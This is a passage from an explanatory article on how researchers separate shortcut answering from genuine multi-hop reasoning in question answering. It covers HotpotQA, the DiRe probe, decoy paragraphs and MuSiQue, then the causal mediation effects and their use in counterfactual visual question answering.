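# Separating shortcuts from multi-hop reasoning in question answering with direct and indirect causal effects

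## Multi-hop questions, shortcuts and causal effects

In multi-hop question answering, a natural language processing task, a system receives a question and some text. It is meant to answer by connecting at least two facts, one of which it needs to find or use the other. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built large datasets of such questions to measure how well language models combine information across documents. Scores rose quickly, but they are hard to interpret because a model can often reach the right answer from a single paragraph. A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without connecting the facts.

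A model can reach the same answer through a shortcut or a proper chain of reasoning, so the answer alone does not show which it used. One causal approach is to ask what the model would have output if part of the text had been absent. The terms for this approach come largely from epidemiology, where researchers wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect on patients passes through an intermediate condition and how much does not.

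### The Adler question

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*. Devorah Adler was director of research for a 2008 presidential candidate. Until when did that candidate serve in the US Senate?

Two of the paragraphs that come with the question are relevant. One is about Adler and includes the fact that she directed research for Barack Obama's campaign. The other is about Obama, who represented Illinois in the Senate from 2005 to 2008. A reader following the intended route finds Obama's name in the first paragraph, then uses the second to find the year his Senate service ended, 2008. The reader needs both paragraphs because the one about Adler has no Senate dates, and the one about Obama doesn't mention Adler, so it gives no reason to think the question concerns his career.

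A model that ignores Adler has no grounds for its answer, but it may still guess well. The words "until when" call for the end of a period, and "from 2005 to 2008" is a period. If no other paragraph contains a date range, the model can match the type of question to the type of phrase and output 2008. This is the shortcut Guo and colleagues have in mind. If another paragraph gave a different senator's dates, the same method would be closer to a coin toss. A cruder shortcut also works here, because 2008 appears in the question and a model could simply copy it. All these routes lead to the same answer, so a grader who compares answers gives them the same mark.

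### HotpotQA and its scores

Most work on this problem uses HotpotQA, a dataset of 112,779 questions written by crowd workers (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Yang and colleagues followed hyperlinks between the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, showed workers a pair of linked paragraphs, and asked for a question that required both. The entity that links the two paragraphs is called the bridge entity (Obama, in the Adler question), and questions of this sort are called bridge questions. A smaller share are comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions by hand and found that 42 had the structure of the Adler question, where the reader must identify the bridge entity before starting the second step, and 27 were comparison questions.

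Workers also marked the sentences they had relied on. The term "supporting facts" refers to both these sentences and the paragraphs that contain them.

In the distractor setting, the one relevant here, a model receives two supporting paragraphs and eight distractors in shuffled order. Yang and colleagues retrieved the distractors from Wikipedia with tf-idf, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. (In the harder "full wiki" setting, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.) Models are evaluated on up to three tasks, which are giving the answer, identifying the two supporting paragraphs, and identifying the supporting sentences. The official evaluation of evidence covers only sentences. The paragraph task appears in later work, including *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) and the experiments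 of Guo and colleagues.

Two scores apply to each test, both usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Exact match, or EM, gives credit only if the output is the same as the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the output is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer is in the output):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a model answers the Adler question with "from 2005 to 2008". One of its four words is in the reference answer, so precision is 0.25 and recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.4, while exact match is 0. On the paragraph test, a model that names only the Obama paragraph has precision 1 and recall 0.5, which gives an F1 of about 0.67 and an exact match of 0. A model that finds half the evidence gets partial credit under F1 but none under exact match, so a method that changes how a model treats half-complete evidence can affect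 one score much more than the other.

Joint scores give a model credit for getting both the answer and the evidence right on the same question. Yang and colleagues calculate joint F1 by multiplying the two precisions together and the two recalls together, then computing F1 from the products. In the distractor setting, their 2018 baseline model reached 58.28 F1 on answers and 66.66 on supporting sentences, but only 40.86 jointly. Its joint exact match was 11.56. Crowd workers reached 91.40 F1 on answers.

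A joint score is a limited remedy for shortcuts, even though it requires a model to identify the right evidence. A model can find the Adler paragraph because the question mentions Adler, find the Obama paragraph because it contains a date range, and report both without using one to locate the other.

### What a model can do with one paragraph

Yang and colleagues knew that some questions would not need two hops. They moved 18,089 mostly single-hop questions into an easy training subset and reserved hard questions for development and testing. They estimated from their sample that a reader could answer about 6% of the remaining questions from just one of the two paragraphs.

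That estimate was probably far too low. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not do multi-hop reasoning because nothing it found in one paragraph could influence its reading of another. It used BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, to read the question with each of ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for the possibility that the paragraph held no answer. It then chose the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score. This model scored 67.08 F1 on the development questions. The best distractor-setting result they listed from the public leaderboard, which used a separate, hidden test set, was 69.76.

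The model could do so well because the type of entity a question asks for often narrows down the answer. One example from Min and colleagues asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The question appears to take two steps, from the reserve to the bonobo and from the bonobo to its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", but only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting at the question word, the model still scored 52.13. If the Adler question were cut this way from its first question word, it would become "who served until when in", which makes little sense but still shows that the answer is the end of a time span.

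People could do it too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when the researchers withheld one of the two supporting paragraphs. Min and colleagues then went through 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 required multi-hop reasoning. In 35, the distractors were too weak to compete with the right paragraph. Another 26 contained more conditions than a reader needs, and 8 were single-hop questions to begin with. (The remaining 4 had faulty annotations.)

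The two estimates differ partly because the two groups were counting different things. The 35 questions with weak distractors may be genuine two-hop questions apart from the paragraphs supplied with them. Someone who had to search all of Wikipedia, where many animals have former names, may well need the second hop. The other 34 are harder to explain this way, since they allow a single hop whatever the distractors are. Not every question had a shortcut, however. On comparison questions that did need both paragraphs, the one-paragraph model scored 54.46 F1, close to chance for questions that mostly have two possible answers.

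Min and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing distractor paragraphs likely to mislead their model, and its score fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After they retrained it on similar distractors, the score rose to 60.10. Later dataset builders changed the questions instead. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes a dataset of multi-hop questions composed from single-hop ones, with combinations selected to require using the answer to one step in the next.

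Both datasets are still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) reports results on 500 HotpotQA development questions, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) on 2,417 from MuSiQue, with exact match as the score.

The 2019 result shows that models *can* use shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how much current models *do*, a distinction Trivedi and colleagues make about earlier work. Suppose a one-paragraph model answers 67 of 100 questions correctly and a larger model answers 70. The difference of 3 need not be the number of questions on which the larger model connected the paragraphs. The larger model might have reached all 70 answers by shortcuts, including a few that the smaller model doesn't use. Or it might have connected the paragraphs on all 70, including the many that a shortcut would also have solved. The scores would be the same in both cases. The one-paragraph model's score is evidence about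 the dataset: at least 67 of these questions can be answered by a shortcut.

Learning about the larger model requires testing that model itself. Trivedi and colleagues did this with the DiRe score, the score a model can reach through disconnected reasoning. In disconnected reasoning, a model produces the right output by trivially combining outputs from parts of the text, none of which contains all the supporting facts. Guo and colleagues instead describe the shortcut and the reasoning as two causal effects of the text on the answer, and try to estimate each.

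### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) uses the example of a trial in which some smokers receive help to quit and others do not. Suppose the trial finds that quitting reduces both heart attacks and high blood pressure, which is itself a cause of heart attacks. How much of the reduction in heart attacks is not due to lower blood pressure?

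Blood pressure is a mediator here, a variable through which one variable affects another. $X$ is the input (quitting or not), $M$ is the mediator and $Y$ is the outcome. The input has a factual value $x$, the one actually given, and a reference value $x^*$ that represents its absence. The potential outcome $Y_x$ is the value $Y$ would take for a particular patient if someone set the input to $x$. Only one of $Y_x$ and $Y_{x^*}$ happens to a given patient at a given time. The other is counterfactual, but we can still ask about it. The difference between the two is the total effect (TE) of the input on that patient. The total effect allows everything downstream of the input, including blood pressure, to change in response.

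The mediator has potential values as well. $M_x$ is the blood pressure this patient would have after quitting, and $M_{x^*}$ is the blood pressure she would have without quitting. $Y_{x,M_{x^*}}$ is the hypothetical outcome if she quits but her blood pressure stays where it would have been had she gone on smoking. The difference between that outcome and $Y_{x^*}$ is the natural direct effect (NDE), which captures whatever quitting does by routes other than blood pressure. In general, the NDE is the change in the outcome when the input changes but the mediator keeps the value it had under the reference input. Subtracting the NDE from the total effect gives the total indirect effect (TIE), the amount that the mediator's response adds when the factual input is present.

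One could also start with the mediator. If the patient kept smoking but had the blood pressure she would have had after quitting, the resulting change in the outcome would be the natural indirect effect (NIE). The total effect minus the NIE is the total direct effect.

The idea goes back to Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that they called the NDE the "pure direct effect" and its complement the "total indirect effect". Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted the definition of the direct effect but changed "pure" to "natural". Some later papers combine the labels. For example, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes pure and total versions of both the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. In this scheme, NDE and NIE are the pure versions.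 Unfortunately, "total" has two meanings here. In "total effect" it means the whole change in the outcome, while in "total indirect effect" it means only that the other part of the cause is already switched on.

A third kind of direct effect, the controlled direct effect, holds the mediator at the same fixed value for everybody, and it answers a different question from the natural direct effect. In Pearl's example, a drug gives a patient headaches, so he takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug works for him only in combination with aspirin. If we fix his aspirin at a normal dose, the drug affects his disease directly, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. If we leave his aspirin at the level it would have without the drug, which is zero, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. The natural version seems right for shortcuts, because there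 we want to know what a paragraph does to the answer when the step that connects it to the other paragraphs stays as it would be if the paragraph were missing, and no outside standard exists for what that step should be.

Pearl also points out that the controlled approach has no counterpart for indirect effects. Fixing the mediator blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct one open, but the direct path has no variable that one could fix to block it. Indirect effects are therefore defined using mixed quantities such as $Y_{x^*,M_x}$. For the aspirin patient, this is his health without the drug but with the aspirin he would have taken if he had been on the drug.

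### Four numbers

In the Adler question, $Y$ is the probability that a model assigns to the answer 2008. The input $X$ is the Obama paragraph, either present ($x$) or replaced by something that represents its absence ($x^*$). The mediator $M$ is whatever computation inside the model connects that paragraph with the others. The numbers below are invented but plausible.

| | Connecting step as it would be without the paragraph | Connecting step as it would be with the paragraph |
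|---|---|---|
| Obama paragraph absent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Obama paragraph present | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The model assigns 2008 a probability of 0.1 when it has neither the paragraph nor the connection, perhaps because the year occurs in the question. When it has the paragraph but doesn't make the connection, the date-range shortcut raises the probability to 0.4. When it somehow makes the connection without access to the paragraph, the probability is 0.2. With both, it is 0.9. The effects are the differences between these probabilities.

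| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $Y_{x,M_x} - Y_{x^*,M_{x^*}}$ | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | $Y_{x,M_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*,M_{x^*}}$ | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | $Y_{x,M_x} - Y_{x,M_{x^*}}$ | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Total direct effect | $Y_{x,M_x} - Y_{x^*,M_x}$ | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | $Y_{x^*,M_x} - Y_{x^*,M_{x^*}}$ | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |

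The total effect of 0.8 can be split in two ways. It is the sum of the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect (0.3 + 0.5), and also the sum of the total direct effect and the natural indirect effect (0.7 + 0.1). Adding the two natural effects does not give the total effect, since 0.3 + 0.1 is only 0.4.

The missing 0.4 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Starting from 0.1, the paragraph alone adds 0.3 and the connecting step alone adds 0.1, which would bring the model to 0.5. In fact it gets to 0.9. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula for this quantity, which it calls the mediated interaction:

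$$Y_{x,M_x} - Y_{x^*,M_x} - Y_{x,M_{x^*}} + Y_{x^*,M_{x^*}} = 0.9 - 0.2 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4$$

This is also the difference between TIE and NIE (0.5 − 0.1), and between the total direct effect and the natural direct effect (0.7 − 0.3). The two splits therefore differ only in where they count the interaction. The first includes it in the indirect effect, through the mediator, and the second includes it in the direct effect. In a linear model there is no interaction, so the two versions of each effect are equal.

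Pearl's paper makes the same point by showing that the total effect of going from $x^*$ to $x$ equals the natural direct effect of that change *minus* the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, the output is 0.9 with everything in place and drops to 0.4 when only the connecting step reverts to its state without the paragraph. The indirect effect of the reverse change is −0.5, so the total effect is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8. The total indirect effect is thus the loss from switching the mediator off when everything else is present. When the parts of a system depend on each other, this loss need not equal the natural indirect effect, which is the gain from switching the mediator on when everything else is absent.

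A treatment can have a positive total effect even when its natural direct and indirect effects are both zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone, so the patient recovers only when both are present.

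An ideal multi-hop question would look much like this. A strict reasoner would need both to know that Obama is the candidate and to have the paragraph with his Senate dates, since neither helps without the other. The outputs in the four cells would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the whole effect would be interaction. The natural indirect effect would be 0, even though the model does nothing but reason, while the total indirect effect (TIE) would be 1. That is a good reason to prefer TIE as a measure of multi-hop reasoning. Guo and colleagues use it too, though their calculation is more complicated because they work with two inputs (one paragraph, and all the rest), each with its own direct effect. However, TIE counts everything that depends jointly on the paragraph and the mediator as reasoning, so the measure is only as good as the case for regarding $M$ as the reasoning step and nothing else.

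Ordinary runs of the model give only two of the four numbers. The output is 0.9 with the Obama paragraph and 0.1 with a stand-in for it, which is enough to compute the total effect. No ordinary run gives 0.4 or 0.2, because the connecting step responds to whatever text the model receives. Robins and Greenland pointed out this difficulty from the start, noting that even a crossover trial, in which each patient spends time both on and off the treatment, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions if the treatment is the only thing the researchers randomize. Pearl later found conditions under which one can compute the average effects from data. Richardson and Rotnitzky object that his conditions include an assumption that no randomized experiment could test, because it relates what happens to a patient under one treatment to what would have happened to the same patient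 under another.

A language model is in some ways easier to study than a patient. Researchers can run it on the same question as often as they like. In principle, they can also record the state of the connecting step in one run and insert it into another, which would give the 0.4 directly, but they need to know where in the network that step takes place. If they don't, they have to get the 0.4 by assuming what the model would output with its reasoning switched off, and both the direct and the indirect effect will depend on that assumption.

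## The case for testing by removing evidence

Trivedi and colleagues avoid that assumption by testing the model's behavior instead of looking for the connecting step. They argue that if a model uses one fact to find another, deleting the first should change what the model does with the second. If the deletion makes no difference, the model probably wasn't relying on the connection. A researcher can check this by running the model on shortened texts and comparing its answers and its confidence in them, without knowing what happens inside the network.

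They don't fully define good reasoning either, because what counts as a meaningful synthesis of several facts depends on the facts and the question, and they consider it somewhat subjective. At a minimum, they require that information from at least one supporting fact affect how the model selects and uses the others. A model may find the first fact in isolation, as long as it then uses that fact to find the next.

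### The DiRe condition

The paper's example question is which country gained independence when the cold war began. One paragraph dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and another mentions India's independence in the same year. A model that reasons properly takes the year from the first paragraph and looks for a country that became independent then, or starts with the year of India's independence and checks whether the cold war began then.

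A model using a shortcut can instead run two separate searches, one for a paragraph about the Cold War and one for a paragraph in which a country gains independence at a stated time. Only one paragraph matches each search, so the model can answer "India" and cite both as evidence without comparing the years.

Deleting paragraphs reveals this model's shortcut. It still finds the India paragraph and answers "India" when the cold war paragraph is removed, and it still finds the cold war paragraph when the India one is removed. Combined, the outputs of these two runs include everything the model produced from the full text. A model that searched for a country that became independent in 1947 would lack the year without the cold war paragraph, unless it had already learned the date.

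The DiRe condition generalizes this test. Let $T$ be the full set of paragraphs and $E$ the supporting facts among them, split into two nonempty parts, $A$ and $B$, with no facts in common. The model runs once on $T \setminus B$, the text without $B$, and once on $T \setminus A$. It performs disconnected reasoning on the question if, for at least one such split, a trivial combination of the two outputs gives the correct result.

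What counts as trivial depends on the task. For answers, it means taking whichever of the two answers, $a_1$ or $a_2$, the model gave with more confidence. For evidence, it means taking the union of the two sets of facts the model picked out, $G_1$ and $G_2$:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} \text{confidence}(a), \qquad \hat{E} = G_1 \cup G_2$$

Suppose the cheating model answers "India" with confidence 0.8 when the cold war paragraph is removed, and another country with confidence 0.3 when the India paragraph is removed. The more confident answer is "India", so the model meets the condition for answers. The union of the evidence from the two runs is the correct pair of paragraphs, so it meets the condition for evidence too. Neither operation lets information from one run influence the other, so any correct result from combining them is reached without a connection between $A$ and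 $B$.

Two supporting facts can be split into two non-empty groups in only one way, but $n$ facts can be split in $2^{n-1} - 1$ ways. Each fact can go in either group, which gives $2^n$ arrangements. Swapping the groups doesn't change the split, so we halve that number and then subtract the one split that leaves a group empty. Three facts allow 3 splits and four allow 7.

Researchers have to try every way of splitting the evidence because a model might connect some facts and not others. Suppose a question asks for the first prime minister of the country that gained independence when the cold war began, and the evidence is three paragraphs about the cold war, India and Nehru. A model might link the cold war to India but find the Nehru paragraph separately, because no other paragraph mentions a first prime minister. Separating the cold war from India breaks that link, so the model recovers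 all three paragraphs only under the split that keeps those two together and puts Nehru on the other side. Trivedi and colleagues count this as disconnected reasoning, since the model never uses the whole chain.

### From the condition to a score

To turn the condition into a measurement, Trivedi and colleagues build a probe, a second dataset generated automatically from the first. Each HotpotQA question becomes two questions with nine paragraphs instead of ten, each missing a different one of the two supporting paragraphs. The model handles the two separately, and the researchers combine its outputs and grade the combination with the usual metrics, such as answer F1. If a question has more than two supporting facts, they do this for every way of dividing the facts into two groups and keep the best score.

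A model can do well on a shortened text and badly on the full one, so its grade on the probe alone isn't quite what we want. The DiRe score therefore takes the lower of the model's two grades on each question and averages these lower grades over all questions. Four invented questions illustrate why this matters.

| Question | F1 on the full text | F1 on the probe | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
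| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

On question 2 the model finds the answer only when a paragraph is missing, perhaps because that paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. Disconnected reasoning can't explain points the model didn't earn with the full text, so this question adds nothing to the DiRe score. On question 3 the model needs the full text. The DiRe score is 0.35, which leaves 0.25 of the model's 0.6 for connected reasoning. Subtracting the plain averages would have given −0.15, but an amount of reasoning can't be negative.

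For this score the model gets no training on the probe. There is also a version for judging datasets, in which researchers train the strongest available model on the probe and report how well it does there, without taking the minimum. The first version estimates how much of a particular model's score disconnected reasoning could account for, and the second estimates how far the dataset allows such reasoning at all. (Guo and colleagues later used the DiRe score to judge their own method.)

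### The results for XLNet

The main experiment used XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019. Many similar models of the time could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while the ten HotpotQA paragraphs together average 1,316 tokens. XLNet could read all ten at once, so it was at least capable of connecting them.

XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on answers, and Trivedi and colleagues attributed only 17.5 of those points to connected reasoning. The other 54.4 were its DiRe score. They ran the same test on a much simpler recurrent network, their own version of the 2018 baseline, which scored 60.2 on answers. They attributed about as many of its points to connected reasoning as they had for XLNet. By this measure, most of the nearly 12 points between the two models came from better disconnected reasoning. A large part of the field's apparently rapid progress on multi-hop questions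 may have come from the same source.

One test of whether the 17.5 is reliable used a version of XLNet that reads each paragraph separately, much like the BERT model of Min and colleagues. Because this model can't connect paragraphs, a sound probe should count its whole score as disconnected reasoning. The model scored 67.4 F1 on answers, and its DiRe score was almost the same.

This check makes it unlikely that the probe misses a thoroughly disconnected model. The full XLNet scored only 4.5 points higher than the single-paragraph version, yet its DiRe score did not account for 17.5 points of its performance. Apparently, XLNet needed the full text to answer many questions that a single-paragraph model could answer.

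That could be because XLNet connected the paragraphs even where a shortcut was available. But XLNet had trained only on texts containing the full evidence, so texts with a missing paragraph may have lowered its score simply because they were unfamiliar. In that case the DiRe score would be too low and the 17.5 too high. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned XLNet on 1% and then 5% of the probe data, enough to familiarize it with incomplete texts. The scores changed little, so unfamiliarity was probably not a large part of the explanation.

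The opposite error is harder to rule out. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it receives only part of the text. It might connect the paragraphs when it has both but guess when it has only one. The probe would then count the question as disconnected even though the model had reasoned properly with the full text.

People behave this way. In the study by Min and colleagues, graduate students did almost as well on bridge questions when a supporting paragraph was missing. A DiRe score for those students would presumably attribute most of their points to disconnected reasoning, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't connect two paragraphs, or that they didn't when both were available.

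Of XLNet's score, 17.5 points come from questions where the model did better with the full text than with the two halves, which is fairly direct evidence that having everything in one place mattered. The other 54.4 points are an upper estimate of what the model earned without connecting facts, since it could have earned them that way. The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that XLNet achieves only the 17.5 points through multi-fact reasoning.

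Even those points may not reflect good reasoning, because the condition detects only models that don't combine the facts at all. Trivedi and colleagues say that it doesn't exclude models that combine them in a silly way, for instance by preferring paragraphs that share words. In the India example, a model that matched the two paragraphs because both contain the string "1947" would pass even if it didn't treat 1947 as the year of any event.

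### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

The same idea suggests a harder test, which is to remove a supporting paragraph. A model that connects facts should detect that the remaining paragraphs are not enough to answer the question, but a disconnected model would not be expected to. In the cold war example, deleting the cold war paragraph leads the disconnected model to pick the next best match, a paragraph about a war that began in 1950. It combines this with India's independence in 1947 and proceeds as if the evidence were sufficient, because it never compares the years.

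Trivedi and colleagues' test, contrastive support sufficiency, pairs each HotpotQA question with three texts. They first set aside one of the eight distractor paragraphs at random. The first text contains both supporting paragraphs and the other seven distractors. In each of the other two texts, the distractor they set aside replaces a different supporting paragraph. All three texts have nine paragraphs, so a model can't tell them apart by counting. The model must label the first text as sufficient and the other two as insufficient, and it gets no credit for its answer on the first text unless it labels all three correctly.

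A model can still use a shortcut here, though with more difficulty. If it can detect the cold war paragraph and the India paragraph separately, it can label the evidence sufficient when both are present. This is another trivial combination, a logical "and", so the researchers built a second probe for it. The probe's texts contain one supporting paragraph or none, and the model has to distinguish these cases as well as produce the usual answer and evidence.

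With the sufficiency test, the DiRe score for answers fell from 59.8 on the original dataset to 40.7 on the transformed one. (These scores describe the datasets, so the 59.8 need not match XLNet's own 54.4.) Ordinary scores also fell, and the single-paragraph model dropped from 67.4 to 44.1. The transformed dataset is a large improvement on the original HotpotQA, but a model that cannot connect paragraphs still gets almost two-thirds of its former score.

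The new test is stricter because a model has to get three things right instead of one, but this grouping alone doesn't explain why scores fell. When the researchers made three copies of each question, deleted a random distractor from each, and required correct answers and evidence on all three, scores barely moved.

Another worry is that some of the "insufficient" texts are sufficient. One HotpotQA question asks whether Greg Costikyan had the same profession as John Dolmayan, the drummer of System of a Down. Deleting the paragraph about Dolmayan should make the question unanswerable, but a distractor paragraph about the band lists him on drums. Crowd workers examined 115 questions, each with one randomly chosen distractor, and found 2 where the distractor could substitute for a supporting paragraph. From that rate, with eight distractors per question, Trivedi and colleagues calculated that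 a human's exact match score would drop by about 6 points for this reason. Their models' scores dropped by about 18 points. The human estimate is projected from two cases and could easily be off by a few points, but it would have to be badly wrong for such distractors to explain the models' entire drop.

### Adding a decoy instead

An earlier approach left the supporting facts in place and added text that made the shortcut fail. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, first sampled 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found that 26 had a shortcut that let a reader locate the answer by matching a few words of the question. One question asks what the father of Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. A model is supposed to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find what he was voted. But no distractor mentions anyone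 else the IFFHS voted for, so a model can find the answer by looking for the vote without identifying the father.

Jiang and Bansal block the shortcut by making a decoy from the paragraph that contains the answer. They replace the answer with a similar word or phrase, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender". They also replace the paragraph's title, wherever it occurs, with the title of an unrelated article, because the title is usually the bridge entity. The decoy matches the words of the question about as well as the real paragraph does, but it is about someone else, so a model that has identified the bridge entity can reject it.

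This procedure wouldn't suit every question. In the Cold War example, the link is a year, and a decoy that changed the country but kept 1947 would create a second correct answer. Aware of this risk, Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of their altered examples and found none in which the decoy contradicted the original answer.

They tested the baseline design that Yang and colleagues had used for HotpotQA. Its exact match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67 when they added decoys. In 96.3% of the cases where its answer went from right to wrong, the new answer overlapped with a decoy. This is good evidence that the model was using the shortcut, and in one respect it is better than the DiRe score, because all the supporting facts were still there and the model didn't have to guess. If it had been following the chain, the decoys shouldn't have mattered much.

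After the researchers trained the model on examples with decoys, its score rose to 37.65. A version that also learned to identify the supporting sentences reached 44.65, almost level with its 45.12 on ordinary questions. However, the models may have learned to recognize decoys rather than to reason. A decoy's borrowed title would give it away if it appeared nowhere else in the text, so Jiang and Bansal added a real paragraph containing the same title. Still, Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model, which had no way to connect paragraphs, also regained most of its lost score after training on harder distractors. A recovery after training is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

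Decoys cannot eliminate some shortcuts. One HotpotQA question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence in one paragraph identifies *The Babadook* as her debut and gives its producers. No decoy can make this a two-step question without contradicting the facts. Removing evidence makes the shortcut easy to detect. If the model still answers correctly without the other supporting paragraph, the question can be counted as one that doesn't require connecting the two paragraphs.

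Trivedi and colleagues compared the two approaches by adding decoys like those of Jiang and Bansal to HotpotQA and calculating DiRe scores. On another of their metrics, the score was 47 with decoys, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both. The combination did best, probably because the two approaches block different shortcuts. Decoys defeat models that find the last step by matching words, while the sufficiency test penalizes models that fail to detect a missing step. However, the sufficiency test may have an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the same idea as the DiRe score.

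### Removing the link from the question

Removing evidence depends on knowing which paragraphs contain the needed fact. If the annotators missed one, deleting the marked paragraphs leaves the fact in the text. *MuSiQue*, which comes from the same group as the DiRe score, addresses this weakness. Its questions are composed of simpler ones, so the researchers know the bridge entity in each. To make an unanswerable version of a question, they delete every paragraph that mentions the bridge entity, whether or not anyone marked it as support.

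They also apply a removal test while building the dataset, this time removing part of the question. The second step of the cold war example is "Which country gained independence in 1947?" They would hide "1947" and give the rest to a strong model along with the text. If the model still answered "India", the second step wouldn't depend on the first, and they would discard the pair. They also discard questions that a model can answer without any text.

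Shortcuts become a bigger problem as the number of steps grows. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Following a chain of $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, while guessing succeeds with probability $r$ for any chain length. With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$, following the chain is more accurate than guessing on two-step questions (0.81 against 0.7) but less accurate on four-step questions (0.66 against 0.7). A model trained only to get answers right would then do better by guessing on the four-step questions, which seem to need reasoning more. The filters aim to bring $r$ below $p^k$. The resulting dataset had a substantially lower DiRe score than HotpotQA, and a single-hop model scored about 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets.

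## The case for subtracting direct effects, first made for questions about images

An alternative to removing evidence is to leave the input whole, estimate how much of each answer's score comes from a shortcut, and subtract that part. Guo and colleagues do this with paragraphs, but the design comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. The shortcut there is to answer from the question alone.

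This shortcut can work well. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual VQA*, note that on an early dataset, VQA v1.0, a model could answer "tennis" to every question about sports and be right about 40% of the time. If it answered "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", it would be right nearly 90% of the time, because people tend to ask about things they can see in the picture.

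VQA v2 reduced the problem by pairing each question with two images that have different answers. A model that sees only the question still gets about 44% right. VQA-CP v2 rearranges the VQA v2 questions so that the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. A question-only model gets about 16% right on this test set.

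### Training with a question-only branch

Two methods from 2019 modeled the shortcut during training so that the main model would learn to rely on it less. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) added a question-only branch to the model. During training, it multiplied the main model's score for each answer by a number between 0 and 1 produced by this branch.

Suppose the question is what color a banana is. Most bananas in the training set are yellow, so the branch gives "yellow" a high number. If the picture shows a yellow banana, the combined prediction is nearly right. In their illustration, the branch lowers the training loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from this example. If the banana is green, the branch raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, and the main model learns more. After training, they discarded the branch and used the main model alone. Accuracy on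 VQA-CP v2 rose from 38.46% to 47.11% with a simple image model that later papers call S-MRL.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a biased model first, then the main model in combination with it. Their simplest version multiplied the two models' probabilities. This is justified if the biased features and the rest of the example are independent given the right answer, which often isn't true. In one artificial dataset, the main model could detect when the bias was unreliable, and it learned to cancel the biased model's contribution. With the biased model removed at test time, the main model overcorrected, giving the answer suggested by the bias 22.5% probability where an unbiased model would give 33%. Their Learned-Mixin method fixed this problem by letting the main model set a weight on the biased model for each example.

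### The question's direct effect

Niu and colleagues objected that discarding the question-only branch throws away useful information. The question "What color are the bananas?" biases the model toward "yellow," but it also narrows the answer to a color. They wanted to remove the bias and keep that context.

Their causal graph has four variables: the question $Q$, the image $V$, the knowledge $K$ that the model extracts from both together, and the answer $A$. $Q$ and $V$ each affect $A$ directly and also through the mediator $K$, so the graph has arrows from $Q$ and $V$ to both $K$ and $A$, and one from $K$ to $A$. The habit of answering from the question alone is the direct effect along $Q \to A$.

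Let $Z_{q,v,k}$ be the score of a candidate answer when the model has the question, the image and the combined knowledge. A star again marks a reference value, so $Z_{q,v^*,k^*}$ is the score when the model has the question but neither of the others. The total effect and the question's natural direct effect both start from the score with everything absent, so that score cancels when we subtract one from the other:

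$$\text{TIE} = \text{TE} - \text{NDE} = Z_{q,v,k} - Z_{q,v^*,k^*}$$

The model calculates this difference for every candidate answer and picks the one with the largest TIE. The name "total indirect effect" is not quite accurate, because the formula subtracts only the question's direct effect. The image's direct effect, along $V \to A$, remains in the result.

### Three branches and a constant

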